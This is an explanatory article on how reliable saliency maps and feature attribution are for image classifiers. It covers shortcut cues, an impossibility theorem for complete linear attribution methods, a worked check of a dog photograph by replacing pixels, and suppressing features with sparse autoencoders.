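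Researchers added a cue (a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To check whether a network had learned the cue, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes and counted how often the label switched to the cue's class. They classed a network as dependent on the cue if the label switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

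They then compared maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. These are the results for the tag in a classifier of dog breeds:

| Maps compared | Pixel gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
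| Dependent and normal networks on images without the tag | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

The first row shows that maps can mark a visible cue that a network depends on. But the second row shows that they marked the tag nearly as strongly when the network did not depend on it. The difference was larger for X-rays of hands (0.67 against 0.46 for integrated gradients). For the blurred background, no method reliably revealed that the network depended on it.

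The third row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps of images without the cue don't reveal the problem. But a similarity of about 0.4 is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the two networks' maps did differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown cues, also by comparing networks with and without the cue. Someone with a single suspect classifier has no normal version to compare it with. Even if they had one, different maps would be weak evidence of a shortcut, because two networks trained on the same images can also produce different maps.

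Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). When the classifier depended on a cue, people who saw only its predictions gave it a median rating of 4. People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about such cues. The maps made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. The median was 2 only among people who had both a warning and TCAV, a method that tests how a concept chosen in advance affects the score for a class.

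A classifier can also rely on the absence of a cue. Google PAIR trained a classifier on photographs in which every cat had a watermark in the corner, and it then labelled almost every photograph without a watermark "dog". For some mislabelled cats, the maps didn't highlight the empty corner. Google PAIR trained a second classifier with watermarks on only half of the cat photographs. It also mislabelled many cats without a watermark, but very few of their maps highlighted the corner. Google PAIR notes that some of these mistakes may be due to poor training rather than the missing watermark.

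### Why the attribution may not answer the question

A better saliency method may not solve these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a family of methods has a basic limitation.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its average output over the baseline $\mu$:

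$$\sum_j\phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb E_{X\sim\mu}f(X).$$

An attribution method is linear if, when a model adds up separate contributions from each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own contribution. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

Suppose a user wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves within a limited range around its present value. There are two possible answers, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls", and the user chooses between them by some rule based on the attribution. Let $s_0$ be the rule's lowest probability of being right for any model where the first answer is true, and $s_1$ the lowest for any model where the second is true. The theorem states that

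$$s_0+s_1\le 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better result than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside the range in question. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

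A model whose only feature is the floor's brightness shows why the theorem is true. The brightness is 1 in the image and 0 in the baseline, so by completeness its attribution must equal the logit at 1 minus the logit at 0.

| Classifier | Logit at 0 | Logit at 0.8 | Logit at 1 | Logit at 1.2 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
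| D | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The floor has the same attribution in A, B and C, but making it slightly brighter leaves A's logit unchanged, raises B's and lowers C's. D behaves like B between 0.8 and 1.2, yet the floor's attribution in D is 0. The attribution depends partly on what the classifier does at the baseline, which is irrelevant to the effect of small changes.

This result covers the worst case, so attributions could still be useful for the networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of several datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing. Pixel gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but not on images. But the image test changed only one pixel at a time, so it is weak evidence about a whole patch of floor.

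Attribution methods can still answer some questions despite the theorem. Most correctly describe a linear model, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs and recording the outputs. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM, because its values needn't add up to the required difference, but that isn't evidence that Grad-CAM is more reliable.

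### Checking the dog photograph

A good check of the bright floor starts with the map's values before software rescales them. If the peak is far lower than in maps of other dogs, the floor looks deep red mostly because of the colour scale. If the floor and the head are nearly tied, the floor's slightly higher value means little.

The next step is to draw the map for the classifier's second choice, "cat", on the same scale. If that map is equally bright on the floor, either the floor supports both classes or the method produces much the same map for every class. If the floor is also bright in a third map, for an unlikely class such as "car", a fault in the method is more likely.

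HiResCAM, which weights each position separately, should then replace Grad-CAM at the same layer. If the floor goes dark in the new map, there is no longer a reason to suspect the classifier. If it stays bright, the floor's pixels still need testing.

Replacing those pixels is the most informative step. The new content should look plausible and include dark floors as well as pale ones, since swapping one pale floor for another can't show whether paleness matters. Replacing patches of the same size elsewhere gives a comparison. Recording both the "dog" logit and its margin over "cat" separates four outcomes:

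| "Dog" logit | Margin over "cat" | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The classifier doesn't need these pixels while the rest of the photograph is present |
| Falls | Unchanged | The patch supports both classes about equally |
| Falls | Falls | The patch helps the classifier choose "dog" over "cat" |
| Unchanged | Falls | The patch counts against "cat" |

In the first case, the classifier might still use the floor as a backup, so it's worth replacing the floor and the next brightest area together. The last case is easy to miss because a map for the "dog" logit wouldn't be expected to show it.

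The same table applies to the map with the bright paws. Covering the paws in the earlier example produced nearly the second outcome in the table, because the paws supported "dog" and "cat" almost equally.

One photograph and one classifier are not enough for a general conclusion. Shifting the photograph by a few pixels shows whether the bright region moves with the floor. If it stays at the same place in the frame, padding is a likely cause. If it moves to the dog's head, the two regions probably had nearly equal saliency scores.

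Repeating the replacement on retrained classifiers shows whether the training data and method tend to produce classifiers that rely on the floor. The original classifier may still rely on the floor even if the retrained ones don't. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. If one classifier relies more on the floor and an equally good one relies more on the head, any single ranking of the floor and the head must be wrong for one of the classifiers.

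Estimating how often the label depends on the floor takes many photographs. If replacing the floor never changes the label in 30 randomly chosen photographs, we can be 95% confident that it would change the label in fewer than about 10% of similar photographs. If it never changes the label in 300, the limit is about 1%.

If the floor affects the classifier's prediction, the best evidence about the classifier's reliability is its accuracy on dogs on other floors. Even if it doesn't, the classifier may still use a cue that is dark on the map. Replacing whole backgrounds and examining the classifier's mistakes can reveal some of these cues.

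### Suppressing a feature inside the network

Replacing pixels works less well for paws than for floors, because a dog without paws looks strange, and that may itself affect the classifier's output. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) leave the photograph unchanged and suppress a feature inside the network instead.

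A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a patch's activations as a much longer list of values, most of them zero. Ideally, each value stands for one recognisable feature, such as blue feathers. If $x$ is the patch's list of activations, the autoencoder computes

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

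Training adjusts the weights $W$ and constants $b$ to bring the reconstruction $\hat x$ close to $x$ while keeping $f(x)$ sparse. To test a feature, Stevens and colleagues change its value in $f(x)$ and reconstruct the activations. They then add back the original reconstruction error, $x-\hat x$, so that details the autoencoder missed aren't lost. If they set feature $k$ to zero, the result simplifies to

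$$x'=x-f_k(x)\,d_k,$$

where $d_k$ is the column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ for that feature. The rest of the network then runs on $x'$, and any change in the output comes from removing the feature.

In one example, a classifier built on CLIP labelled a photograph "blue jay". Reducing the "blue feathers" feature changed the label to "Clark's nutcracker", a similar bird without the blue. In another, Stevens and colleagues used a DINOv2 model that labels each part of a scene. When they suppressed the "sand" feature in every patch, the model relabelled the sandy areas as "earth, ground" and "water", while the labels for the rest of the scene hardly changed.

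For the dog, someone could suppress a "paw" feature in every patch and record the "dog" and "cat" logits. This would test how much the classifier relies on paws more directly than a saliency map can. It could also catch paw information that had moved to patches over the floor, which replacing the paws' neighbours would miss.

The method requires people to search for a suitable feature by hand and name it after looking at images that activate it strongly, so a feature called "paw" might instead respond to fur near the ground. The evidence so far is mostly selected examples, with no measure of how often suppression works as expected. Stevens and colleagues also warn that the effects become harder to understand in more complex tasks.

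If suppressing a paw feature changes nothing, the result is especially hard to interpret. Other features may also carry information about paws, and any of that information the autoencoder failed to capture is added back with the reconstruction error. A large change needs a control, because removing any strong feature could disturb the network. Suppressing unrelated features of similar strength would show how much of the change is specific to paws.
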